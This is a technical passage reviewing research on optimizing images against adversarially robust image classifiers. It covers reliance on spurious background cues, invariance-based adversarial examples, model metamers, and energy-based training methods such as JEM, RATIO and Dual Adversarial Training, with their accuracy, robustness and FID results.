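Most real photographs of a class would therefore fall below the threshold for a robust network. The search has to find pictures that the network classifies more confidently than most real ones, which could favour exaggerated colours and contrast. Consistent with this, searches against the most robust networks covered a squared distance of about 600, while a typical CIFAR-10 photograph lies about 450 from a noise picture, judging by the usual spread of pixel values. The threshold may also cause some of the fall in dimension with robustness, because raising it can only shrink an accepted set, and it removes more from networks that are rarely confident.

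Lowering the threshold would probably not make the pictures more recognizable. A search that stops at a probability of 0.6 makes fewer changes than one that continues to 0.9, so it has less chance to build an object and keeps more of the noise. Overshooting plausibly explains garish pictures of horses, but not samples that never contained a horse. A fairer rule would set a separate threshold for each network and class, such as the median probability that the network assigns to real photographs of that class.

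### What one optimizer reaches

Each search stops at the first picture that passes the threshold, so it finds pictures at the edge of the accepted set that it can reach from noise by raising the classifier's confidence. The set also contains real photographs that the network classifies confidently, but a search from noise is unlikely to reach them. Because the searches don't sample the set evenly, we can't use their results to estimate what fraction of it looks like noise or how large it is.

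This bias is less of a problem when judging whether a classifier is safe to optimize against. That judgment depends on what a search finds, and gradient ascent from noise is an obvious search to try. But the results apply only to that search, and another can end at a different image. For example, when Gaziv and colleagues started from noise with a budget of 30, people usually named the intended animal. Their classifier was trained on larger pictures with an L2 limit, so the difference in results could come from the classifier, the search or the forced choice.

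Requiring several networks to accept the same picture would shrink the target. When Fort and colleagues averaged the predictions of independently trained standard networks, the dimension of the slice needed for a search grew roughly in proportion to the number of networks, as long as that number was small. If one network needed a 50-dimensional slice and the pattern held for ten, the search would need about 500 dimensions, and the set of pictures all ten accept would still have more than 2,500.

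## Recognizable images that are still wrong

The searches from noise mostly failed by producing images that nobody would mistake for a dog or a frog. A search can also end in a clear picture that is not what its user wanted. This can happen if the classifier gives high scores to things that merely accompany a class, such as its usual background, or if the classifier's answer stays the same while a picture turns from one class into another.

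### Cues that accompany a class

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, studied background-like cues in a linear model that predicts a number from input features. The number depends only on some of the features, which they call core. The others, which they call spurious, correlate with the core features but add nothing to a prediction that already uses them. With enough data, ordinary training gives the spurious features no weight.

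Adversarial training changes this. They prove that against an attacker with budget ε, the average squared error is

$$L_{p,\varepsilon}(\theta) = c_2\,\sigma_\theta^2 + \big(c_1\sigma_\theta + \varepsilon\|\theta\|_q\big)^2$$

θ is the list of weights, and $\sigma_\theta$ is the standard deviation of the prediction error on unaltered inputs. The constants are $c_1 = \sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80$ and $c_2 = 1 - c_1^2 \approx 0.36$. The attacker's distance measure *p* sets *q* through 1/*p* + 1/*q* = 1, so *q* is 2 for L2 attacks and 1 for L-infinity attacks. The term $\varepsilon\|\theta\|_q$ is the most the attacker can change a prediction. Adversarial training therefore favours weights that keep this term small, even if they make predictions on unaltered inputs slightly worse.

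Suppose nine spurious features copy one core feature exactly. A model can put a weight of 1 on the core feature or 0.1 on each of the ten and make the same predictions on unaltered inputs. An L2 attacker can push the prediction by ε in the first case but only by about 0.32ε in the second, because it has to split its budget across ten features. An L-infinity attacker can change every feature by ε, so it can push the prediction by ε in both cases. Spurious features help against L-infinity attacks only if they vary on a larger scale than the core feature, since the model can then give them smaller weights.

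Real spurious cues copy the core feature imperfectly. Suppose all ten features have a variance of 1, and each of the nine spurious features has a correlation of 0.8 with the core feature, with independent errors. The number to predict is the core feature plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. For L2 attacks, the weights that minimize the formula have less than 1% of their squared length on the spurious features at a budget of 0.1, 51% at 0.5 and 72% at 1. For L-infinity attacks, the spurious features get zero weight at any budget unless their scale is more than 1.25 times that of the core feature.

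Moayeri and colleagues measure a linear model's reliance on spurious features by the share of its squared weights that falls on those features. An L2 search puts the same share of its squared change into them, because a linear model's input gradient is its weight vector.

In the model trained with an L2 budget of 1, a gradient search starts from an input whose core feature is −1 and whose spurious features are all 0. When the search has raised the prediction to 0.5, the core feature is 0.06 and each spurious feature is 0.57. The true value is then about 0.06, since it depends only on the core feature. With an ordinarily trained model, the same search would have to raise the core feature to 0.5. The robust model's result would correspond to a picture of a half-changed animal in front of a background typical of the target class.

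The photograph experiments compared twenty adversarially trained ImageNet networks, ten trained against L2 attacks and ten against L-infinity attacks, with standard networks of the same two designs. Four of the five datasets can directly test whether a network relies on backgrounds and similar cues.

| Dataset | Measure | L2 training | L-infinity training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-9 | Accuracy lost when an object's new background comes from a random class instead of its own | Larger loss than standard in 9 of 10 networks | Larger loss in 5 of 10 |
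| Waterbirds | Accuracy lost when land birds appear over water and water birds over land | Larger loss in 10 of 10 | Larger loss in 6 of 10 |
| RIVAL10 | Sensitivity to noise on the object, relative to noise on the background | Falls as the training budget rises | Also falls |
| Salient ImageNet-1M | Sensitivity to noise on regions that define the class, relative to other regions | Falls as the training budget rises | Does not fall |

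The evidence that L2 training increases reliance on backgrounds is consistent. On ImageNet-9, for example, random backgrounds reduced the accuracy of a standard ResNet-50 by 9.7%, and that of one trained with an L2 budget of 5 by 18.9%. With L-infinity training, five or six networks out of ten showed the effect, which is about what we would expect if the training made no difference. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that L-infinity training did not increase reliance on backgrounds in Salient ImageNet-1M because its 1,000 classes have similar backgrounds. A small change to a background can then make it typical of another class, so an attacker can easily corrupt the cue.

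The fifth dataset, ObjectNet, contains photographs of household objects in people's homes. Adversarially trained networks lost a larger share of their ImageNet accuracy on it than standard networks did. On photographs with added noise or blur, which keep their usual backgrounds, all the networks lost roughly the same share. Moayeri and colleagues attribute the ObjectNet result to backgrounds, but the dataset also shows objects from unusual angles, which may themselves be harder for robust networks.

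A spurious cue can even make a classifier look more robust. In another experiment, they tinted most pictures from five CIFAR-10 classes slightly red and most pictures from the other five slightly green. Accuracy under attack was higher when the link between tint and class was stronger, provided the test pictures had the same link. The difference in accuracy between the strongest and weakest links was up to four times as large under attack as on clean pictures. A classifier that relied more on the tint would therefore score higher on a standard test of robust accuracy.

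These experiments measure accuracy, not the results of optimization, but the linear example suggests that a search for a water bird could raise the score by putting a lake behind a land bird. In a real case, the horse-and-zebra classifier associated horses with blue sky, though the problem came from L-infinity training and the L2 classifiers avoided it. The linear theory can account for the association with sky, because the backgrounds of just two classes may differ a great deal, but it doesn't explain why the L2 classifiers avoided it.

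### Changes that robust classifiers ignore

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) studies invariance-based adversarial examples. In these, a small change to a picture changes the label people give it but not the classifier's answer, the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example. The paper uses MNIST because it was the only dataset on which classifiers could resist large perturbations.

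Their program takes a digit and looks for the closest training picture of a different digit, after trying small rotations and shifts. It then changes the original to look more like that picture, within a fixed limit. One version changes as few pixels as possible, each by any amount, and another may change every pixel by up to 0.3 or 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw the picture gave it the same new label.

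The few-pixel version succeeded on 55 of 100 digits, changing about 26 of 784 pixels on average in the successful pictures. When each pixel could change by at most 0.3, the program succeeded on 21% of digits and the researcher on 26%. With a limit of 0.4, the program succeeded on 37% and the researcher on 88%.

Tramèr and colleagues then gave the program's successful pictures to several classifiers. The table shows how often each classifier's answer matched the new human label.

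| Classifier | Few-pixel changes (55 pictures) | Up to 0.3 per pixel (21 pictures) | Up to 0.4 per pixel (37 pictures) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Adversarially trained, L-infinity budget 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| Adversarially trained, L2 budget 2 | 27% | 5% | 19% |

All three classifiers recognized 99% of clean digits. The standard one also misclassified many of the altered digits, so robust training worsened an existing weakness. Most of the altered pictures lie outside the region where the robust classifiers were trained to keep their answers, but the 0.3 pictures lie inside it for the L-infinity classifier. It kept its original answer on all 21 of these, as it was trained to, and each answer was wrong.

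A mathematical guarantee of robustness doesn't prevent this. Other researchers had proved that their MNIST classifier would keep the correct answer on at least 87% of test digits under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the program's 100 pictures at that limit, the classifier gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people on only 63%. A classifier that always repeated the original label would also score 63%, because people had changed their answer on the other 37 pictures. On the digits altered by hand, the researchers' classifier agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but the researchers had assumed that no change of this size alters what a digit is.

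Photographs can have the same problem. Tramèr and colleagues changed a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph to a pineapple with a perturbation of L2 norm 19, and a hermit crab to a strawberry with one of norm 22. Random perturbations of the same norms were barely visible. Robust ImageNet classifiers are usually trained against L2 perturbations of at most 3, so training does not force them to ignore such replacements. On CIFAR-10, however, some defences train against changes of 32/255 per pixel, about the size Tsipras and colleagues used to turn images into other classes.

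This kind of error matters most when the classifier is a constraint and the search optimizes a different score. For example, a program might edit a photograph to make it more striking, accepting an edit only if a robust classifier still labels the image "goldfinch". A classifier trained with too large a budget could keep that label even after the bird had become a pineapple. The edited picture would be clear and its score would be high, so neither the classifier nor an automatic check for noise would catch the mistake.

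### Model metamers

Tramèr and colleagues looked for changes that a network ignores close to an original picture. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (*Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, 2023) removed the distance limit and examined every stage of a network, not just its answer. In vision research, metamers are physically different stimuli that look identical to people, such as two mixtures of light that produce the same colour. A model metamer is a picture that produces nearly the same activations in a network as a given photograph, whatever it looks like to people.

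To make one, they recorded a photograph's activations *A* at a chosen stage, started from noise, and ran 24,000 steps of gradient descent on the pixels to minimize

$$\frac{\|A - A'\|}{\|A\|}$$

where *A′* is the activations for the changing picture. They kept a result only if its activations matched those of the photograph more closely than any of a million random pairs of training pictures matched each other, and if the network gave both pictures the same class. Once two pictures match at one stage, they match at all later stages too, because each stage depends only on the one before it. A network can therefore discard information as a picture passes through it but cannot recover it.

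About twenty people took part in each experiment. On each trial, they saw a photograph or a metamer for 300 milliseconds, then a noise pattern, and then chose one of 16 categories, so random guessing would be right 6% of the time. Their accuracy on unaltered photographs was similar to or higher than the 89% measured in an earlier laboratory version.

Metamers from the early stages of standard networks closely resembled the original photographs, and people recognized them. Recognition fell through the later stages, which in a ResNet-50 come after each of four blocks of layers, then after an averaging step, and then at the class scores. At the last stage it was close to chance, and many of the metamers looked like noise. The same happened in all ten standard networks in the main experiments, including some trained on much larger datasets. Training without labels didn't solve the problem, and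 neither did training on pictures with altered textures to make a network rely more on shape.

Adversarial training helped most at the later stages. Feather and colleagues tested five adversarially trained networks of two designs, and people recognized the metamers of each significantly more often than those of the matching standard network. Training with random perturbations of the same size gave no such benefit. However, late-stage metamers from every network were still much harder to recognize than photographs, and many were unrecognizable. The forced choice among 16 categories also makes the metamers seem more recognizable than they were.

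Smoothness penalties during the search also made a standard network's metamers easier to recognize, but adversarial training helped more, so it must have done more than remove fine-grained noise.

More robust networks did not reliably have more recognizable metamers. Across 26 visual networks, the rank correlation between robustness and recognizability was 0.73, but this mostly reflected the difference between networks with and without adversarial training. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, it was 0.31, which was not statistically significant. Two modified versions of AlexNet, an older convolutional network, resisted attacks equally well, yet one had much more recognizable metamers than the other. The classifier with the best score on a robustness leaderboard therefore may not be the one whose internal features best match human perception.

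A final-stage metamer matches nearly all the class scores of a real photograph, but people looking at it often can't tell what the photograph showed. A search that only raises one class score is less constrained, because the other scores can take many different values while that one is high.

Much of what each network ignored was peculiar to that network. Other networks' average accuracy on the metamers closely tracked people's accuracy. Metamers from adversarially trained networks were also easier for other networks to classify, which suggests that robust training removes some of these peculiarities. Feather and colleagues propose using other networks to screen for pictures that people wouldn't recognize.

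Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, optimized an image to match a photograph's activations in three or four networks in turn, taking ten steps on each network and repeating the cycle 4,000 times. Using several networks makes a pattern that only one of them ignores less likely to remain in the image. They matched activations at about 20%, 50% and 80% of each network's depth, and counted how often around 25 other networks gave the image the same class as the photograph.

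At the deepest of these stages, single networks mostly produced unrecognizable pictures. Groups of robust networks and a group of standard convolutional networks both produced recognizable ones, though the robust groups' pictures looked clearer and more natural. Averaged over the judging networks, recognition was 48% at the early stage, 55% at the middle stage and 42% at the late stage. In the researchers' earlier experiments, late-stage recognition had usually been below 20%. Combining several standard convolutional networks therefore achieved part of what robust training achieves.

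Robust transformers were an exception. Their metamers looked natural, but other networks often put them in a different class. The pictures may have lacked details that identify the object. The judging networks could also have been wrong, since small distortions can make them misclassify a picture that is still clear to people. The study had no human participants, so it can't show which explanation is right. Its late stage is also only 80% of the way through each network, whereas the metamers that people found hardest in the earlier work came from the last stages.

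### Why a larger training budget can make things worse

Training with a larger perturbation budget helps against noise, because a search must then make a bigger and more structured change to raise the score. But if the budget is large enough to turn an image into one of another class, it also trains the classifier to keep the original label when that label is no longer correct.

For each picture, Tramèr and colleagues consider the length of the smallest change that gives it a different human label. If the budget is shorter than this, the classifier may still react to meaningless changes that exceed the budget. If the budget is longer, the classifier has to ignore a meaningful change. For the goldfinch photograph, this length is at most 19, but many longer random changes leave the bird easily recognizable. No single L2 budget can make the classifier respond to the meaningful change and ignore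 the longer random ones. Replacing L2 with a better distance measure is also hard. Tramèr and colleagues prove that a measure that always places pictures of the same class closer together than pictures of different classes is as hard to build as a perfect classifier, since comparing a new picture with known examples would then always give the right answer.

Tramèr and colleagues use an artificial problem to explain how a classifier can be too robust and still do well on test data. The true class is the sign of a first feature, which is always +0.5 or −0.5. A second feature is +1 or −1 and agrees with the class only 50.5% of the time in the underlying distribution. It agrees about 95% of the time in the collected dataset, because the people who assembled the data left out unusual cases.

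An L-infinity attacker with a budget of 0.6 can reverse the sign of the first feature but not the second. Under attack, a classifier that uses only the second feature is therefore about 95% accurate on the collected data, while one that uses only the first is always wrong. Adversarial training with this budget favours the second feature, even though the first determines the true class. The resulting classifier makes both kinds of mistake. Reversing the first feature changes the true class but not the classifier's answer, and a search for the other answer can reverse the second feature without changing the true class. Moayeri and colleagues found the same effect of scale in L-infinity training, where the model relied on spurious features once they were larger than the core ones.

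One such feature in MNIST is the number of bright pixels in a digit, which is a useful clue to whether the digit is an 8 and remains useful under changes of 0.4 per pixel. It would be a poor clue among digits in general, which vary much more in size and thickness than MNIST's centred and straightened ones.

Keeping the budget below the distance at which labels change doesn't fully avoid the problem. Tramèr and colleagues trained a series of MNIST classifiers with L-infinity budgets from 0 (standard training) to 0.4. The larger the budget, the less often the classifier agreed with people on the altered digits, and even classifiers trained with budgets below 0.1 did worse than the standard one. A classifier trained at 0.2 was also more likely than the standard one to miss label changes at 0.3 and above. Agreement improved when the training attack also rotated and shifted the digits, but classifiers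 trained with large budgets still did worse than the standard one. These results are for small images of digits, so they don't show at what budget the problem would start for photographs.

The MNIST results are compatible with the metamer experiments, in which adversarial training made the changes that networks ignore more like those that people ignore. Tramèr and colleagues studied only the effect of small changes on the final answer, while a metamer can differ from its photograph by any amount but must match it at an internal stage of the network. A robust network can therefore ignore fewer meaningless patterns across all possible pictures and still ignore more of the meaningful changes close to a given picture. The first property helps when generating pictures from scratch, but the second can make the classifier miss meaningful edits to an existing picture.

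## Training a classifier on the inputs that optimization finds

Ordinary adversarial training teaches a classifier about small neighbourhoods of real images, but a search can travel dozens of times farther. One remedy is to run long searches during training too, and teach the classifier to reject the images they find. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Scalable Energy-Based Models via Adversarial Training*, with a method called Dual Adversarial Training (DAT). Their classifiers generate ImageNet pictures about as well as some dedicated generators. The method depends on treating a classifier's outputs as a measure of how probable an image is.

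### A classifier as an energy function

Softmax turns logits into class probabilities and discards their overall level. In 2019, Grathwohl, Wang and colleagues proposed using that level too, in what they called a Joint Energy-Based Model (JEM). They treated the negative of a logit as an energy, where low energy means that an image and a label are probable together:

$$E(x,y) = -f(x)[y], \qquad p(x,y)=\frac{\exp(f(x)[y])}{Z}$$

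Here $f(x)[y]$ is the logit of class *y*, and *Z* is the total of the numerator over all classes and all possible images. Nobody can compute *Z*, but it is the same for every image, so it doesn't affect gradients or comparisons between images. Adding up over the labels gives a density for the image alone:

$$p(x)=\frac{\sum_y \exp(f(x)[y])}{Z}, \qquad E(x) = -\log\sum_y \exp(f(x)[y])$$

Suppose a classifier with three classes gives one image the logits 5, 0 and 0 and another image −5, −10 and −10. It assigns both to the first class with a probability of 98.7%. Their energies are −5.01 and 4.99, so on this reading the first image is about 22,000 times as probable as the second. For a given label, the usual classification loss is the same for both images because it depends only on the class probabilities. Ordinary training therefore leaves the density largely unconstrained.

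JEM training makes the density meaningful by maximizing $\log p(y\mid x) + \log p(x)$. The first term is the usual classification objective. The gradient of the second is

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}[\log p(x)] = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim \text{data}}[-\nabla_\theta E(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[-\nabla_\theta E(x)]$$

Training JEM to assign higher likelihood to real images lowers their energy and raises the energy of images drawn from the model's own density. To draw such images, Grathwohl and colleagues started from noise and repeatedly stepped down the energy gradient, adding a little random noise each time. JEM thus already trained a classifier on images that a search had found. But the training was unstable, partly because nothing stops the energies from growing without limit. Yin and colleagues also note that JEM's direct successors stayed at 32 × 32 pixels.

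### What adversarial training does to the energy

The classification loss is a difference of two energies:

$$-\log p(y\mid x) = E(x,y) - E(x)$$

Lowering this loss on an attacked image lowers the energy of that image with its correct label and raises the image's overall energy. JEM's gradient has the same two parts, but it applies the first to real images and the second to samples from the model. *A Unified Contrastive Energy-based Model for Understanding the Generative Ability* (2022) uses this kind of connection to explain why adversarially trained classifiers can generate images. In 2021, Zhu and colleagues described adversarial training as flattening the energy landscape around real images, since it lowers the energy of the high-energy adversarial examples nearby.

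Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Classifier Can Do More*, measured the flattening on CIFAR-10. The average energy difference between a picture and its attacked version was 10.18 for a standard classifier, 5.93 for JEM and 1.46 for an adversarially trained one. If these are the energies $E(x,y)$ that they also plot, the difference is the drop in the correct class's logit, so it is close to a direct measure of robustness. It doesn't cover images that the attack can't reach.

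### Low confidence around unrelated images

In 2020, Augustin, Meinke and Hein extended adversarial training to images that belong to none of the classes. Their method, RATIO, adds a second term to the robust classification loss:

$$L_{\text{robust}} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x\sim \text{unrelated}}\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|\le \varepsilon_o} L_{\mathrm{CE}}\big(x', \tfrac{1}{K}\mathbf{1}\big)\Big]$$

The target $\tfrac{1}{K}\mathbf{1}$ gives each of the *K* classes the same probability. The inner search slightly changes an unrelated picture to make the classifier as confident as possible about some class, and training then pushes the classifier's output back towards this target. For CIFAR, the unrelated pictures came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a large collection of small web images.

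Yin and colleagues report that on CIFAR-10, RATIO kept the accuracy and robustness of adversarial training and lowered the FID of generated images from 28.41 to 21.96. On CIFAR-100, FID worsened slightly, from 23.59 to 24.17.

RATIO was designed mainly to detect unrelated images. The usual measure, AUROC, is the chance that the classifier is more confident about a random real test picture than about a random unrelated one, so guessing gives 0.5. The CIFAR-10 RATIO classifier scored 0.9999 against uniform noise, even after an attack had moved each noise picture by up to 1.0 in L2 distance to raise the classifier's confidence. The adversarially trained classifier scored 0.85 before the attack and 0.79 after it. On CIFAR-100, however, the two methods scored about the same on unaltered noise (0.78 and 0.79).

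RATIO adds new neighbourhoods to the training, but each is still small, so a long search that starts from an unrelated picture soon leaves the neighbourhood that RATIO covered.

### Dual Adversarial Training

DAT drops the distance limit around unrelated images. It builds on *Learning Energy-Based Models with Adversarial Training*, in which Yin, Li and Rohde (2022) trained a network to tell real images from adversarially altered unrelated ones, without using classes. Each DAT update uses three kinds of image.

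The first kind of input is a real image that PGD has altered to raise the classification loss, changing it by an L2 distance of at most 0.5 on CIFAR and 3 on ImageNet. Training on such images with their correct labels is ordinary adversarial training.

The second kind is the result of a long search. The program picks an unrelated image and a class *y′* at random, and takes *T* steps of length η that raise the logit of that class:

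$$x^{t+1} = x^{t} + \eta\,\frac{\nabla_x f(x^{t})[y']}{\|\nabla_x f(x^{t})[y']\|_2}$$

The search moves the input toward lower energy. Only the number and length of its steps limit how far it can go from the starting image. For ImageNet, the starting images were 300,000 photographs from another collection, Open Images, whose labels didn't overlap with the ImageNet classes.

The third kind is an unaltered real image, apart from mild cropping and flipping. A real-versus-found loss then compares it with the found image:

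$$L_{\text{real/found}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[\log \sigma(-E(x))] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{found}}[\log(1-\sigma(-E(x)))]$$

The logistic function σ turns the energy into a probability that the image is real. If *S* is the sum of the exponentiated logits, this probability is $S/(S+1)$, so the loss works as if the classifier had one more class, "found by a search", with its logit fixed at zero. As in JEM, training lowers the energy of real images and raises the energy of found ones. Here, though, the gradient from each image shrinks once the classifier confidently classifies that image correctly, which keeps the energies from diverging.

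The arrangement resembles a GAN in which one network is both generator and discriminator. The classifier learns to distinguish real images from images produced with its own gradients.

Training has two stages. The first is ordinary adversarial training, and an existing robust classifier can take its place. The second continues training with the adversarial training loss and the real-versus-found loss added together. Some networks use batch normalization, which rescales activations using statistics of each training batch. For these networks, Yin and colleagues froze the statistics in the second stage because the real-versus-found loss otherwise oscillated and never converged. On ImageNet, the second stage took about one pass through the training photographs or less and raised the estimated total computation by 5 to 36%.

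The robust classification loss also keeps stage two stable. Let *J* be the matrix of the logits' gradients with respect to the pixels. Adversarial training with an L2 limit approximately penalizes the largest factor by which *J* can stretch a small change in the input, and no single logit's gradient can be longer than that factor. When Yin and colleagues replaced the robust loss with an ordinary one in a test on ImageNet, the gradients grew by orders of magnitude late in training. Yin, Li and Rohde had earlier needed a separate penalty to prevent this.

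### Accuracy, robustness and image quality

The table compares DAT with the adversarial training it started from. Robust accuracy is accuracy under AutoAttack with an L2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR and 3 on ImageNet. *T* is the maximum number of search steps during training.

| Dataset and network | Training | Accuracy | Robust accuracy | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, wide ResNet | Adversarial | 92.4% | 75.7% | 28.41 |
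| | DAT, *T* = 40 | 91.9% | 75.8% | 9.12 |
| | DAT, *T* = 50 | 90.7% | 74.7% | 7.57 |
| CIFAR-100, wide ResNet | Adversarial | 72.2% | 47.8% | 23.59 |
| | DAT, *T* = 45 | 65.8% | 45.9% | 10.73 |
| | DAT, *T* = 50 | 60.1% | 42.6% | 9.53 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Adversarial | 64.9% | 40.0% | 15.12 |
| | DAT, *T* = 15 | 61.3% | 40.0% | 6.87 |
| | DAT, *T* = 30 | 56.0% | 37.1% | 5.28 |
| ImageNet, wide ResNet | Adversarial | 71.3% | 45.9% | 37.33 |
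| | DAT, *T* = 65 | 58.8% | 40.7% | 4.94 |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-L | Adversarial | 78.3% | 33.4% | 44.46 |
| | DAT, *T* = 110 | 75.8% | 56.4% | 3.29 |

FID improved by a factor of about 2.5 to 13, depending on the network. In a breakdown on CIFAR-10, the real-versus-found loss lowered FID from 33.04 to 15.35, and using milder image alterations for that loss lowered it further, to 9.07. (The starting value differs from the one in the table, and Yin and colleagues don't explain why.)

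Longer training searches gave better pictures and lower accuracy. Accuracy fell most on CIFAR-100 and on the two ResNets. ConvNeXt-L, a newer convolutional design, lost only 2.5 points despite having the longest searches. Its robust accuracy rose a lot, mostly because the first training stage used L-infinity attacks and the second used L2 attacks, the type used to measure the robust accuracy in the table. When Yin and colleagues used L-infinity attacks in both stages, accuracy under those attacks fell slightly, from 59.4% to 57.9%.

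Among the adversarially trained ImageNet networks, image quality got worse as accuracy rose. The wide ResNet was more accurate and more robust than ResNet-50, but its FID was more than twice as high, so here too a better score on a robustness benchmark did not guarantee a better optimization target.

### How the classifier reached an FID of 3.29

The FID of 3.29 is for 256 × 256 ImageNet pictures. It was computed by comparing 50,000 generated pictures, split equally among the classes, with the full training set. Each generated picture started as an Open Images photograph, which the program changed in 36 steps of length 8, each raising the logit of the chosen class. The program used no separate generator and did not limit the total distance.

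This FID matches that of VAR-d16 (3.30), a generator that builds a picture in stages from coarse to fine, and beats those of two well-known diffusion models (3.60 and 4.59). The larger diffusion model DiT-XL/2 (2.27) and a larger version of VAR (1.73) do better. But the robust classifier of 2019 had an FID of 36.0, so the gap between classifiers and generators has narrowed a great deal.

Yin and colleagues picked the number of search steps by trying a grid of values, and they kept the version of the network that had the best FID during stage two. Both choices favoured the reported 3.29. That result therefore depends on stopping the search after a tuned number of steps, and running it until the score stops rising might give a different one.

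The starting photographs also supply natural textures and much of the variety, but most of the match with ImageNet comes from the classifier. For the ConvNeXt-L network with only adversarial training, the best number of optimization steps was zero, so its FID of 44.46 is that of unaltered Open Images photographs. Optimizing them against that classifier only raised the FID. DAT's search, by contrast, lowered it to 3.29. In the slides for their conference talk, Yin and colleagues mention that traces of the original backgrounds remain in the generated pictures.

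They also trained a CIFAR-10 classifier without unrelated photographs, starting every search from uniform noise. The searches needed 105 steps of 0.4 instead of 50 steps of 0.1. Accuracy and robustness were about the same, and FID was 11.98 instead of 7.57. The sample pictures were recognizable and matched their classes. By contrast, the searches from noise by Salvatore and colleagues mostly failed, even against some of the most robust CIFAR-10 classifiers. However, those searches ran until the classifier was 90% confident, and the classifiers had never trained on the results of such a search.

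FID also did not reflect at least one visible defect. Pictures from the ConvNeXt-L classifier that kept L-infinity attacks in training had an FID of 4.11, close to the L2 version's 3.29, but they looked grainy and had scattered bright pixels, while the L2 version's were smooth. The L-infinity version also used L-infinity steps to generate its pictures, so the grain could come from the training, the generation steps or both.

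### Changing real photographs

Yin and colleagues also started from real training pictures and moved them towards another class within a fixed L2 budget, to make counterfactual explanations. For each target class, they computed FID between the altered pictures and real pictures of that class. RATIO's classifier reached an average confidence of 0.89 in the target class at a budget of 8, with an FID of 43.18. DAT's classifier reached about the same confidence at a budget of 4, with an FID of 25.53.

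They conclude that DAT's pictures are more faithful to the target class at equal confidence. That is probably right, but pictures that have moved half as far keep more of the real photographs they started from, and this alone may improve their FID. No people judged the pictures, so we don't know how many would have named the target class.

The smaller distance makes it easier to see what would change the classifier's output, because the edit is small and clean, but it is a drawback for anyone relying on the classifier to identify what a photograph showed. In one published example, a photograph labelled as a bullfrog started with a 3% probability for "bullfrog" and 7% for "common iguana". With a budget of 50, one search raised "bullfrog" to 92% and another raised "common iguana" to 99%. Both results may look convincing, and the score can't be used to tell which animal was in the original.

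### Aligning energies near real images

Jiang and colleagues took a different route to a classifier that is accurate, robust and able to generate. Their method, EB-JDAT, keeps JEM's sampling and robust classification, and adds a term for images close to real ones:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\tilde{x}\ \text{near}\ x}\big(E(\tilde{x}\mid x) - E(x)\big)\Big]$$

The inner search looks for the nearby image whose energy exceeds the real image's by the most, and training reduces that difference. DAT instead searches for distant images with low energy, and training raises their energy.

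On CIFAR-10, the better version of EB-JDAT had 90.4% accuracy, 66.3% accuracy under AutoAttack with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, and an FID of 27.42. DAT generates much better images on the same dataset, with an FID of 7.57. Their robustness figures aren't comparable, because DAT's attacks used an L2 limit. The EB-JDAT paper's introduction gives 68.76% as the AutoAttack result, but its table lists that figure as the accuracy under a weaker, twenty-step PGD attack and gives 66.12% for AutoAttack.

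EB-JDAT is about ten points more robust than the best adversarial training method that Jiang and colleagues list for the same network. Most of that lead seems to come from something other than the energy terms. With only the robust classification loss and neither energy term, AutoAttack accuracy was still 62.96%, although that run collapsed at epoch 41. The energy terms stabilized training and greatly improved image quality, lowering FID from 173.53 to 42.57 with the term for nearby images alone and to 39.67 with JEM's sampling added.

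Matching energies near real images therefore makes a classifier a better generator without any distant search, but it gives no direct reason to expect the classifier to reject the inputs that a distant search finds. Jiang and colleagues tested larger images only on a 100-class subset of ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, where accuracy was 63.0%, and 32.4% under AutoAttack.

### An ideal solution with a flat top

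Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Discriminative-Generative Modeling via Dual Adversarial Training*, an earlier version of the paper, work out what DAT would learn under ideal conditions. They assume unlimited data, a network that can represent any function, and a search that always reaches the lowest energy anywhere. Writing $D(x) = \sigma(-E(x))$ for the probability that an image is real, training then solves

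$$\max_{D}\;\min_{p_T}\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{p_T}[\log(1-D(x))]$$

where $p_T$ is the distribution of found images. The search always goes to wherever *D* is highest. If *D* were above one half in some places, all the found images would gather there, and the loss would push those places down. The process settles when *D* equals one half on every real image and is no higher anywhere else.

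A value of one half means an energy of zero. The exponentiated logits of a real image then add up to 1, so each logit is the logarithm of a true class probability:

$$f(x)[y] = \log p_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)$$

For a photograph that clearly shows a dog, the dog logit is 0 and the other logits are far below 0. For an image outside the real data, every logit is 0 or less.

This is close to what someone who optimizes against a classifier would want. No input has a higher logit for "dog" than an unambiguous photograph of a dog, so a search can't raise the logit by moving away from real images. The logit is also flat across clear photographs of a class, so exaggerating the class's features doesn't increase it. Searches against robust classifiers often overshoot into garish colours, which would not raise the logit here.

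But the guarantee allows a nonsense image to score as well as a real one. Outside the real data, the energy only has to be zero or more, so an image of noise with an energy of exactly zero would satisfy the conditions. A search could therefore end at nonsense, even though the ideal classifier never scores it better than a real image.

The guarantee covers logits and energies but not class probabilities. An image far from the data could have a logit of −50 for "dog" and −60 or lower for everything else. Its energy would be very high, which correctly marks it as unrealistic, but with few classes, softmax would still give "dog" a probability above 99.9%. Many programs optimize the probability, and the ideal solution doesn't protect them.

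An energy that is flat over the real data also doesn't help if the data are unbounded. In Barratt and Sharma's example of two overlapping normal distributions, every point on the line is possible data, so the ideal energy is zero everywhere. The logit for a class keeps rising as a point moves farther to that class's side, so the best-scoring point is still infinitely far out. The problem would be milder for photographs, because their pixel values are bounded.

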